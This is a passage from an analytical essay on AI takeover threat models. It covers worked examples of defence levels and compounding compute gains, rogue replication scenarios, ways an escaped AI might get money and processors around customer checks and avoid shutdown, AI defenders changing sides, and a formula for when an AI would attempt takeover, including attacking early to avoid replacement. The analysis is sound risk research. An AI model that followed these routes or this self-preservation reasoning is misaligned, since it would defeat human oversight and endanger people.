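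Now suppose a government pays for better security at small firms and raises their defence level to 5. The easiest foothold is now a regional cloud, at 4. An AI at 4 can collect only 300 units, so it needs 5 to reach 350. Both early steps have become harder, but the takeover still requires 10, because the strongest state was always the obstacle. (Fewer criminals will rob the small firms, which may be reason enough to protect them.)

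So far the computing power has been something the AI must have, and it hasn't made the AI any stronger. Suppose instead that 350 units add 3 points to the AI's capability, perhaps because it can run more copies of itself. The strongest state still has a defence level of 10, but an AI that starts at 7 can now get there. The starting capability needed for each step is as follows:

| Step | Original levels | Small firms raised to 5 | 350 units add 3 points | 350 units add 3 points, small firms raised to 5 |
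|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Collecting 350 units | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongest state | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Whole takeover | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The gain from the computing power lowers the starting requirement from 10 to 7, and hardening small firms alone does not raise it again. Even if small firms were impossible to breach, an AI at 7 could take all the computing power it needs from the large clouds. Raising only the large clouds to 8 wouldn't help either, because the AI needs 350 units and small firms and regional clouds hold 400 between them. But if the large clouds and the small firms both went to 8, the AI would need 8 to collect its 350 units, and the requirement for the whole takeover would rise to 8.

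### When gains compound

In that calculation the AI gets stronger only once. Suppose that another 2,000 units would add 3 more points. An AI that starts at 4 can collect 400 units and rise to 7, which lets it take 2,000 more from the large clouds and rise to 10, enough to overcome the strongest state. The starting requirement therefore falls to 4, but it now depends heavily on how hard the small firms are to beat. If beating them required a capability of 5, an AI at 4 would get only 300 units and could go no further, so the requirement would rise to 5. If the small firms were out of reach altogether, it would rise to 7.

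Those results depend on the assumption that the AI gains no capability until it has 350 units. If 300 units gave it one extra point, an AI at 4 could go back and beat the small firms at level 5, then continue as before. The example still puts numbers on the dispute between the single-gap and strongest-defender framings. At the original defence levels, the AI needs a capability of 4 if its gains compound and 7 if they stop after one round.

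Some evidence suggests that more computing power makes an AI more capable. Anterola and colleagues report that results on the cyber range improved by up to 59% as models went from using 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text they process), with no sign of levelling off. But the improvement was roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the last. An AI would therefore need to obtain larger and larger amounts of computing power to keep growing more capable, and the largest supplies tend to be the best guarded.

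Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model compounding directly. They imagine a group of *N* misaligned AI agents that work together to take over computing resources and use them to run more agents. In each period, a joint attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one, and over the same period the group loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for example because someone finds them and shuts them down. The group grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is smaller. If each agent worked alone, its chance of success wouldn't depend on the size of the group, so only a more capable agent could turn decline into growth. Crawley and Tanaka assume that cooperation makes a larger group more likely to succeed:

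$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate of a test group of *N*<sub>0</sub> agents, and *β* measures how much cooperation helps. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need 20% to make up for their losses, so the group would shrink in a laboratory test. With *β* at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts its failure rate by only 2.4%. But a group of more than about 463 agents would grow, even though no single agent is more capable.

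The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If cooperation helped twice as much, it would fall to about 86 agents. If losses were a quarter higher, it would rise to about 2,900, and if *μ* were larger than *κ*, the group could never grow. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't claim that any existing group of agents is near such a threshold. Little data exists to settle whether any group is. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of up to 16.

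They also assume that resources never become scarce and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour the attacker, and both look doubtful over a long period of growth. A growing group would use up the easy targets first, as the AI in the worked example does, and then face harder ones. The model is more convincing as a warning about tests on small groups than as a forecast of unlimited growth.

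### Early breaches and alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the defenders don't react. But if somebody notices the AI stealing computing power, the strongest defenders may prepare. In the worked example, suppose the theft raises the strongest state's defence level from 10 to 12. An AI that gains 3 points from the theft can then start at 9, which is still easier than attacking the state directly at 10. If the defence level rises to 14 instead, the AI would need to start at 11, so the theft makes the takeover harder. The theft helps the AI only if it strengthens the AI more than it strengthens the defenders, and if the defenders don't take the computing power back.

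Each extra theft is another chance of being noticed, so the AI might do better to rob one large target, even though that takes more capability.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies a similar choice for states that hold secret means of attack, where using one today may prevent its use later. The choice depends on stealth and persistence, which the University of Michigan explains in *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*. Stealth is the ability of a means of attack to stay undiscovered if its owner uses it, and persistence is its ability to stay undiscovered if its owner waits. The less persistent it is, the sooner the owner should use it. An AI with a foothold that somebody might close next month would have the same reason to hurry, even if it wasn't yet strong enough to succeed. That would help the defenders, who would face a weaker attempt.

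An alarm helps only if people act on it, and according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster would do little by itself to slow companies racing to build powerful AI. In its model, the fear of a worse disaster affects the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. Only a change in the payoffs, such as making companies liable for the harm, would alter the race. This result is theoretical and applies to a winner-takes-all contest. Strengthening one's own defences is easier than giving up a lead, so a state could well respond to an AI break-in by protecting its own networks while its companies kept racing.

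### Defences that change over time

The defence levels in the example describe a single moment, and they change at different speeds. Shaffer and Voicu report that organisations have historically fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their software vulnerabilities each month. At the faster rate, an organisation would fix half of today's vulnerabilities in a little over two months, and about 2% would remain after a year. At the slower rate, fixing half would take ten months, and 44% would remain after a year. New vulnerabilities also keep appearing, and Shaffer and Voicu cite a forecast that more than 65,000 will be publicly reported in 2026.

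Old vulnerabilities currently matter less than these figures imply. Shaffer and Voicu estimate that the daily risk of exploitation 90 days after disclosure may be only about a tenth of the risk on the first day, partly because attackers move on to newer targets. That decline reflects how past attackers behaved, though, and an AI with plenty of labour to spare might have no reason to move on.

Neglected targets may fall further behind, because their owners can't make much use of AI defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this argument to countries that lose access to the best models because of price or another government's export restrictions. In the example, small firms might stay at 2 while the large clouds and the strongest state move further ahead.

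Suppose an AI starts at 3 and gains 2 points a year, while regional clouds gain half a point a year and the strongest state gains 2. The AI catches up with the regional clouds in eight months and can then collect the 350 units of computing power. It starts 7 points behind the state, and waiting doesn't narrow that gap because both improve at the same rate. The computing power cuts the gap to 4 points, where it stays. The AI can overtake a defender that improves as fast as it does only by gaining extra capability along the way, and only if the defender doesn't gain as much extra.

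The difficulty of the hardest step can also change. Anterola and colleagues note that some stages of a biological attack have depended on hands-on skill that AI could not easily supply. AI tools and automated laboratories are already lowering those barriers, so they treat the reassurance from a difficult step as temporary and in need of monitoring. The same caution applies to takeover. If Christiano's worry about AI defenders came true, the strongest state's defence level could fall from 10 to 6 with no change in its budget, and the capability required for the whole chain would fall with it.

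## Scenario studies of getting money, computing power and footholds

An AI might get money, computing power and footholds by going after only weak targets. Scenario writers disagree about how much of each it could get this way.

### METR's rogue replication study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. The paper made the most detailed early argument that AI agents might run outside anyone's control, pay for their own computing power and copy themselves. METR looked for a barrier that would reliably prevent this and didn't find one.

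METR based its estimate of income on an existing crime, in which fraudsters use email to trick businesses into paying them. It reckoned that AI agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents would find it harder to buy processors because they aren't legal persons, but METR thought front companies would probably get them past basic identity checks. Otherwise they could buy gaming processors from shops. METR estimated that these made up about 10% of the computing power then used to run AI models. The population of agents might grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

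That range is wide partly because nobody knows how much hardware each worker would need. Suppose the agents earned $200 million a year and rented processors at $2 an hour (both figures are assumptions). They could keep about 11,400 processors running all year, enough for about 1,100 workers if each needed ten processors, or about 114,000 if each processor could run ten workers. Running a million workers would take a much larger income or a much more efficient model.

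METR also doubted that the authorities could shut such a population down, because the agents could spread themselves over many small clusters of processors. After talking to experts, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

Even so, METR ranked the replication threshold below others, such as the ability to speed up AI research. The argument for this ranking is that a large hidden population isn't itself a catastrophe. Its members would still need a way to cause catastrophic harm, and an AI that had one could probably use it from inside the company that built it, where it would have more computing power and nobody would be hunting for it.

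More recently, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) examined present systems rather than future ones. It found that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal unauthorised deployment. METR based this on information from the companies, on benchmarks and on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks, but they did much worse when a challenge called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. The 2024 argument against a shutdown depends most on these weaker skills, because it assumed that agents would be good at hiding.

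### Footholds

Getting a foothold is a weakest-link step because one careless computer owner is enough, but the size of the model affects how many owners have suitable machines. To run a model, an AI needs its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and enough processor memory to hold them. An Nvidia H100 AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a typical server contains eight H100s. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would therefore need at least eight servers, or 64 processors, with fast connections between them. Very few neglected computer systems come close to that. A model a hundredth of the size would fit on one processor, so a great many neglected computers could run it.

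An agent could also operate without a copy of its weights by running on a cheap rented computer and sending requests to a commercial AI service, as any customer does. Almost any machine would then serve as a foothold, but the AI company could stop the agent by closing its account, so the agent would depend on this much stronger party not noticing it.

The first target may also be a strong one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about how outsiders might detect a loss of control, describes a scenario in which an AI at a major laboratory makes legitimate-looking requests for extra computing power and, over several weeks, copies itself to outside servers. By the time researchers notice and try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The servers could belong to anybody, but the AI had to get past its own developer to reach them, and few organisations have more reason to watch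 it closely.

An AI whose developer publishes its weights does not face that obstacle. Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a variation on the AI 2027 scenario, starts its first wave of escaped systems this way in mid-2026. Some people run the published model with too few safeguards, while others deliberately send copies out to replicate, often with some cryptocurrency to get them started. The AI can then be much less capable, because people have already done the hardest part of the step for it.

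### Money

The agents would need to reach a total amount of money, which could come from many victims. If the average fraud brought in $50,000 (an invented figure), earning $200 million a year would mean defrauding 4,000 businesses, or about eleven a day. The agents could choose only poorly defended ones. But they would also need to turn the proceeds into money they could spend, which Herley thought was the main limit on human thieves.

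*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that pay for their own operation, points out that ordinary banking is difficult for an agent because it has no legal identity. Cryptocurrency avoids this problem, since whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the money in it, but it helps only if sellers of computing power accept it or somebody will exchange it. If all the copies of an agent draw on one wallet that a developer controls, the developer can stop them from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the funds. Separate wallets avoid this, but then each copy has to earn enough to cover its own costs.

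Agents could also earn money legally. In Ånestrand's scenario, 70% of the escaped systems do nothing but make money, by legal and illegal means, and many of them pass some of it on to the people who released them. One objection is that legitimate companies can rent the same processors and run the same models, and competition between them should push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of running it. Suppose an hour of AI work costs a legitimate company $1 and sells for $1.10. An escaped agent that pays $1.50, because it has to use intermediaries and keep moving, loses 40 cents on every hour it sells. Crime would still be profitable if it brought in more than $1.50 an hour, although human criminals with AI tools would be competing for the same victims.

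The scenario has about 100,000 agents by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. By early October 2026 there was no public sign of anything close to that. Agents that hid successfully would also leave no public sign, but 100,000 agents, most of them trying to make money, should leave many victims and customers. At the least, the forecast appears to have been too fast.

### Computing power

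The difficulty of getting computing power also depends on how much the AI needs. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the world's working AI processors amounted to about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The last column of the following table is a judgement, and the rest is calculated from those figures and the examples above.

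| What the AI wants | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Whom it would have to beat or buy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a 5-terabyte model | 64 | 0.0004% | One careless seller |
| What $200 million a year would rent | 11,400 | 0.07% | A few dozen sellers who don't look closely |
| One processor in a hundred | 160,000 | 1% | Many sellers in several countries, with none raising the alarm |
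| As much as a leading laboratory | Up to 1.3 million | Up to 8% | The largest owners, or a large part of everyone else |

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. If the same share applies to the processors in operation, everyone else has about 4.6 million. An AI that avoided the five largest owners would need more than a quarter of those to match the average of the three laboratories, and some of their owners are also large and careful. METR's 10% figure for gaming processors is probably too high now, because companies have bought so many processors for data centres since 2024.

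An AI that buys or rents what it needs doesn't have to defeat anyone in the usual sense, because the sellers want its money. In Ånestrand's scenario, a cloud company notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually demanding work, and realises the customer may be a very capable AI. The company expects the authorities to confiscate its machines without compensation if it reports this. Instead, somebody there copies the model's weights and sells access to them. The story is invented, but the incentive is realistic. As with the forgotten server, most of the harm would fall on people other than the owner of the machines.

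### Whether sellers can keep AI systems out

People who think replication is a minor threat often concede that police can't stop AI-run crime. But they argue that governments can stop the proceeds from being spent on computing power, because there are far fewer sellers of processors than potential victims of fraud. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, like those banks follow. The companies would verify customers' identities, log what they use, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a milder proposal by Egan and Heim, in which companies would only count the processor-hours each customer uses and flag customers nearing a limit, without looking at their data or code.

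Customers can get around checks on large purchases by splitting them. If checks began at 1,000 processors, an AI that wanted 11,400 could spread them over a dozen accounts with different companies, or in different countries, and each company would see only an ordinary small business. Usage records usually stay with the company that collected them, and they don't cover machines that people own themselves. Stricter rules would also conflict with other laws. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports objections that customer checks conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring customers' activity on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with techniques that protect confidential data.

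People who take replication seriously add that identity checks have to work nearly everywhere. At least one buyer has reported renting three servers of eight H100s without any identity check. This is only an anecdote, but 24 processors could run many smaller models. If most countries tightened their rules, a few might keep theirs loose to attract customers. An AI could also pay, deceive or persuade a person with a clean record to buy on its behalf, as it does in Ånestrand's scenario after governments introduce very thorough checks.

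Rules on the processors themselves might do better than rules on customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers how an international agreement might limit AI development as smaller facilities become enough to reach a dangerous capability. It concludes that preventing uncontrolled purchases stays manageable, because inspectors can track each processor, but detecting hidden facilities becomes intractable. The analysis concerns governments that break a treaty, and it assumes an enforcement system that doesn't exist. It also leaves out older and general-purpose chips without built-in security features, which an escaped AI might look for first.

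The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Someone who thinks escaped AI systems would be very hard to eliminate need not think they could collect 5% of the world's processors, and someone who thinks governments can cut off their supply need not think governments could find every copy. Survival is a weakest-link step, because one lax seller is enough to keep an AI going. Growth depends on how many processors the AI can get, so customer checks can limit it even if some purchases get past them. If sellers who control 99% of the processors refused to deal with escaped AI systems, the remaining 160,000 processors would still be far more than an AI needed to survive, but the AI would have to compete for them with the remaining sellers' legitimate customers.

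Escaped AIs that nobody can remove could still do damage, even if their population never comes near a leading laboratory in size. They would have more chances to improve, and the copies better at avoiding detection would be the ones that remain. If governments later agreed to slow AI development, escaped systems would not be bound by the agreement, and fear of them might make some governments less willing to sign. This danger is slower than the single-gap framing suggests.

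### A low bar

Replication on a modest scale doesn't seem to require exceptional ability. An AI would have to rent servers, install its weights, keep the software working and deal with people who expect payment. A decent software engineer could probably do most of this. Staying hidden from a determined search is harder, but human hacker networks and insurgent groups have lasted for years against well-funded opponents.

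Stopping an army or keeping control of a country requires much more. Ånestrand's first escaped systems have the hacking skills of human professionals, and most of their attacks on infrastructure fail. Those with destructive aims do best against organisations such as disaster relief operations, which have weaker defences because human attackers normally ignore them. They also offer to help terrorists, but aren't yet good enough to contribute much to weapons of mass destruction. So in this scenario AI systems can replicate long before they can take any of the later steps.

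If a replication test shows that an AI clearly couldn't get computing power and avoid shutdown on its own, that is strong evidence that it wouldn't be dangerous as an escaped system, since everything else it might do from outside depends on staying in operation. It is much weaker evidence that the AI would be safe if it stayed where it is, because a company might give it wide access to internal systems with few controls. If the AI can replicate, that shows it can manage one of the easier steps toward a takeover, but not that it could take over.

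The sceptics' most important argument is that an escaped AI may not keep up with the leading laboratories. It has to avoid its pursuers while the laboratories build better models in the open, with far more computing power. If it can't improve as fast as they do, it falls further behind the defenders every year. Meanwhile the laboratories will have deployed millions of copies of other models, some on sensitive work such as AI research. A misaligned system among those would already have the access it needed, as in the world Christiano describes.

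### What weak targets cannot supply

Copies of a model can run in separate places because each copy works alone, but training a much better model is easiest with many processors in one place, constantly exchanging data. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* finds that even leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An AI that wanted a comparable cluster would have to deal with the same companies, which run some of the world's best-defended computer systems. In Ånestrand's scenario, escaped systems without such a cluster can only adjust their existing weights and improve the software around them. They get better models mainly when somebody steals or releases one.

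Distributed training may weaken this limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training is harder to recognise when it is spread over several providers. The more capable the models people can train this way, the less protection the largest clusters provide.

Suppose an AI controlled 160,000 processors, 1% of the world's total. If the total doubled each year and the AI couldn't get any more, its share would fall to about 0.13% after three years. To keep its 1% share, it would have to obtain 1% of all new processors sold. Only a handful of companies make processors, so governments can monitor new ones much more easily than they can trace those already sold. Governments worried about escaped AI would probably start by monitoring new ones.

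The AI would also have to hold on to what it gets. Suppose it has 100 hidden clusters, and investigators have a 20% chance of finding each one in any given month. After a year, it would have a 99.9% chance of surviving on at least one cluster, but it could expect to have lost 93% of its computing power unless it replaced clusters as fast as investigators found them. If the clusters shared a supplier, a wallet or a mistake, finding one might lead to the rest, and survival would be much less certain. Growth also makes detection more likely, since a bigger operation spends more money, deals with more people and leaves more traces.

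In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They identified working out who was responsible as one of the main needs, since this would shape how other countries responded. An AI that could pass for a criminal gang or a foreign government might gain months while investigators looked for the wrong culprit.

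If the search failed, the remaining options would be drastic. Vermeer's 2025 paper for RAND examines three that the United States might use against a rogue AI spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. All three have uncertain prospects and risk serious damage to everyone else. Governments would therefore be reluctant to use them against a mere nuisance, so an AI might be safe if it stayed small. Governments would have much more reason to accept the damage if the AI grew large enough to threaten a state.

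Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares four earlier scenarios that make very different assumptions about how an AI could gain resources, without trying to say which is most plausible. In one, an AI called Clippy gets enormous resources from weak targets before anyone can respond. It pays for computing power through a cryptocurrency scheme, gets past customer checks easily and takes control of a billion devices. When governments try to shut down the internet, they mostly cut off the companies that obey them. In another, defenders respond before any AI gains such resources, because several weak agents escape early and frighten countries into nationalising computing power. Escaped AI systems are then only one problem among many.

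In a third scenario, an AI called U3 avoids this problem. It escapes without anyone noticing, but most of its further improvement happens at the company that built it. The escaped copies work with the ones still inside, so U3 never has to gather a laboratory's worth of processors from careless outsiders.

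## Scenario studies of overcoming the strongest states and laboratories

An AI that had escaped its developer and got what it needed from careless sellers would still face everyone able to undo its gains. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and if an AI overcame eight of them, the ninth could still destroy its data centres. The leading laboratories may also have better AI than the one attempting the takeover. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An escaped copy of a published model would therefore start out weaker than the best AI available to its opponents.

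People can also reverse an AI's partial success. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes a fictional logistics AI, LogiCore-7, that passes its developers' safety tests and then quietly spreads copies of itself through connected systems. The developers' checks miss the copying, but separate security monitors detect unusual traffic, and other monitors detect how much computing power the AI is using. Together, these warnings lead people to isolate the AI and shut it down. The scenario assumes that the later monitors don't have the same blind spots as the developers' checks.

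A strong defender also needs permission to act. Barten and Martin sort defensive AI by the legal role it might fill. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. Police can act only after a crime and only on their own territory, so they couldn't stop an AI that gained power lawfully or from abroad. An army can act abroad but may start a war, and a secret service runs the same risk if somebody discovers what it did. The misaligned AI's owner may also refuse to have it stopped, because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over. Law-abiding defenders have advantages such as money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. But the strongest state's defence level depends partly on how quickly it can decide to use what it has, and an AI may find it easier to delay that decision than to win a fight.

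### Outnumbering humanity

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could overcome the combined forces of the whole world. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, summarises an older argument that a superintelligent AI could invent weapons and make plans that humans couldn't match. Karnofsky sets this argument aside because he thinks AI systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough if there were a great many of them.

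His estimate of how many rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies of the system for a year on the computing power used to train it. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

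The figure depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, and would fall to 3 million if each needed a hundred times as much. Under the two assumptions used above for METR's rogue agents, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could run between 1.6 million and 160 million workers if they did nothing else. Karnofsky was describing a later world, in which human-level AI arrives around 2036 and people have built most of this AI population themselves because it is profitable.

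He asks readers to accept the strong premise that, for some reason, humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. This premise matters most for his answer to the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could overcome the others. He replies that if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, the outcome depends on how their total number and resources compare with those of humans. Under his premise, the AI systems that governments use for defence would side with the attackers. But if only a tenth of his 300 million copies were misaligned, those 30 million would face the other 270 million as well as the humans, and the large AI population would favour the defenders.

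Even with an advantage in numbers, the AIs would be vulnerable at first, because humans could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky thinks they would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could run servers safely and build up military strength. They might get one through human allies, by deceiving the company whose servers they run on, or through a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough destructive power, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries. The AIs would not have defeated the strongest states, but those states would have held back while the AIs grew. This requires the states to misjudge the danger for some time, and Karnofsky thinks they well might, since its full scale could stay ambiguous.

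Slowing down the use of AI would not necessarily remove the danger. If people kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, a single escaped AI would have little competition for the rest. Carl Shulman has compared this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. The limits on buying processors discussed in the previous section would then be the main obstacle to one escaped copy becoming a very large population.

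### Defenders that change sides

Christiano's scenario requires less of the AI than Karnofsky's does. He assumes only that many AI systems have the same flaw and can see when a takeover attempt would work, not that they set out to cooperate against people. In his 2023 talk he said that if every system then trained with deep learning had turned on humanity at once, people would probably have been all right. He expects that to change as AI takes over more of the work, including monitoring and law enforcement. Even in his optimistic future, AI systems acting together could take over, but people waited to reach that point until they had good reason to be confident that the systems wouldn't try. He called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of a takeover at "tens of percent", well short of very likely.

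The revolt he fears could spread in stages, as each AI system that misbehaves convinces others that humans are losing control. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer early defectors it would take to set off the revolt.

A small example shows how little might separate a harmless incident from a takeover. In a hypothetical country, ten AI systems run important services. The first will misbehave unprompted, the second will join once it sees one other system misbehaving, the third once it sees two, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten end up misbehaving. If only the second system were different, and it also waited for two others, the first would misbehave alone and the other nine would help people shut it down. The two groups would behave identically until the first system misbehaved, so nobody could use a record of good behaviour to tell which group they had.

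Copies of a single model would probably all have the same tipping point, so an outbreak would be less likely to start but more likely to include every copy. Buying defensive AI from developers who train their systems differently should help if the differences affect the flaw that matters. This would be hard to check in advance, for the same reason that good behaviour reveals so little.

In both arguments, the strongest defenders fail mostly because their own AI stops defending them. Someone who expects governments to keep trustworthy AI, or to keep enough of their forces independent of AI, can accept nearly all of the reasoning and still expect a takeover attempt to fail.

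### What would be sufficient

Barten and Martin argue that even loyal and strong defenders could be strong in the wrong place. Their "single domain theorem" states that a defence fails if an attacker can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. They contrast this with the usual hope of a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which each layer has holes but the other layers cover them. The domains they consider include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology, and they suggest that making an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon might be enough for takeover.

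As worded, the theorem is close to true by definition. Under the rule for combining steps, a domain that suffices by itself is a route with only one step, and the AI needs only enough capability for its easiest route. The theorem is a useful warning against averaging across domains, since excellent network security does not protect a country that an AI could defeat in some other way. But its practical importance depends on whether any single domain really is sufficient. Their rough table of domains, which they call speculative, rates attackers as strongly favoured in biology and moderately favoured in cyberspace. An advantage in a domain is far from sufficient for takeover, since criminals can win most of their contests with firms for decades without controlling anything.

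Mass-casualty weapons are the best test because they could do so much harm. A weapon that killed nine people in ten would leave more than 800 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. Whether they could retake control would depend on who they were and what they still had. Killing many people is a quantity step, because an attacker can do it by reaching enough badly protected ones. But to leave nobody able to reverse the outcome, the attacker must also defeat the best-protected people, such as governments in shelters and crews at sea, which is a strongest-defender step.

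The AI would also have to survive the effects of its own attack. Its computers need electricity, spare parts and people to install them, so it might not last long if most of those people died. Robots could do this work instead, and in the world Christiano describes, where AI systems already run factories and data centres, an AI might manage without human workers. A weapon that would be self-defeating at a low level of automation could therefore be sufficient at a higher one, even against the same defences.

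An AI might instead use such a weapon to make threats. Barten and Martin describe a hypothetical AI that persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, uses the weapon once, and threatens to use it again unless humanity obeys. For this to be enough to take over, every state able to resist would have to give in and keep giving in. Nuclear-armed states have threatened one another since the middle of the last century, and their threats have been much better at deterring attacks than at making anyone hand over their government. A credible threat might get others to leave the AI alone, which is what Karnofsky's headquarters needs. That would be dangerous, but the AI would control only one place and would need something more to control everyone.

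Much of the remaining disagreement is about how capable the AI would be. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, thinks defences like theirs would work against AI of roughly human ability, buying months or years of safety, but not against an AI that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. A sufficiently capable AI may have many single steps available that would each be enough to take over. Barten replied that people seem to hold very different views of how powerful the most advanced AI will become, and that defenders should prepare both for a world where attackers win and for one where defenders win.

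### When an attempt is worth the risk

Arguments for takeover risk often assume that the AI would succeed easily. If it might well lose, whether it tries at all depends on what it would lose. Let *W* be how good a successful takeover would be by the AI's own standards, *F* how good a failed attempt would be, and *B* the best it could expect from behaving well. An AI that weighs these up will attempt a takeover if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

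$$p > \frac{B - F}{W - F}$$

The values in this table are invented, with a successful takeover always worth 100:

| The AI's situation | Value of behaving (*B*) | Value of failing (*F*) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will keep running and doing work it values | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Ordinary work gives it nearly all it wants | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Its developer will soon replace it | 5 | 0 | 5% |
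| Its developer will soon replace it, and failing is no worse | 0 | 0 | Anything above zero |

Scruples also matter, especially when the defenders are strong. Suppose the AI in the first row dislikes deceiving people enough to take 20 off the value of any attempt that involves deception. It now needs an 80% chance of success. An AI certain to win would still go ahead, since 80 is better than 60, but one with a 70% chance would not. An AI with a hundred routes to takeover can also look for one that involves no deception, which an AI with only one route can't do. Training that gives an AI fairly crude inhibitions could therefore be useful if the AI would struggle to beat strong defenders, but would help very little if it could win in many ways.

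The table also shows why an AI might attack before it is ready. According to Barten and Martin, the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a model facing replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us", because it can't wait to be sure of winning. Say an AI has a 5% chance today and would have a 60% chance in three years. If there is a 50% chance each year that its developer replaces it, it has a 12.5% chance of still being there, and waiting gives it a 7.5% chance overall, so it should wait. If the yearly chance of replacement is 60%, waiting gives it only 3.8%, and it should act now. (These figures treat failure and replacement as equally bad.)

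Replacement creates this pressure only if the AI cares about its own survival or expects its successors to have different goals. Otherwise, it could leave the attempt to a successor. A developer could also give a model more reason to behave by promising to keep old models running, but the model would have to believe the promise.

Barten and Martin expect early attempts for other reasons too. An AI may misjudge its chances, or cause a crisis while pursuing a smaller aim than controlling the world. They call one version a "blitz", in which a fairly capable AI without deep strategic foresight attacks infrastructure and extorts money and help, hoping that chaos will give it room to consolidate. Most such attempts would presumably fail against strong states, but they could still kill people, and defenders would learn something from them that a patient AI would hide. A state that is safe from an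 AI that insists on an even chance of winning may still be attacked by a desperate AI that accepts one chance in twenty.

### Starting inside a leading laboratory

An AI that was the strongest laboratory's best model might not have to beat that laboratory, because it would already have its computing power and its employees' trust. In Karnofsky's account, such systems might appear to work hard for the company while using its servers for their own ends. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started unauthorised deployments, but these would not have been highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

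An AI that works on its own successors might also influence what they want. thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. Faster progress inside laboratories leaves an escaped AI further behind, but it makes a misaligned AI that stays inside more dangerous, because everyone else would be relying on that AI as part of the laboratories' lead.

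A misaligned AI that started inside the strongest laboratory would still have to overcome the other laboratories and the states. If four laboratories had equal computing power and independent AI systems, an AI controlling one of them would be outmatched three to one. It would have to get further ahead before anyone noticed, or count on the other laboratories' systems to join it, as Christiano fears.

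### Recruiting or capturing a weaker state

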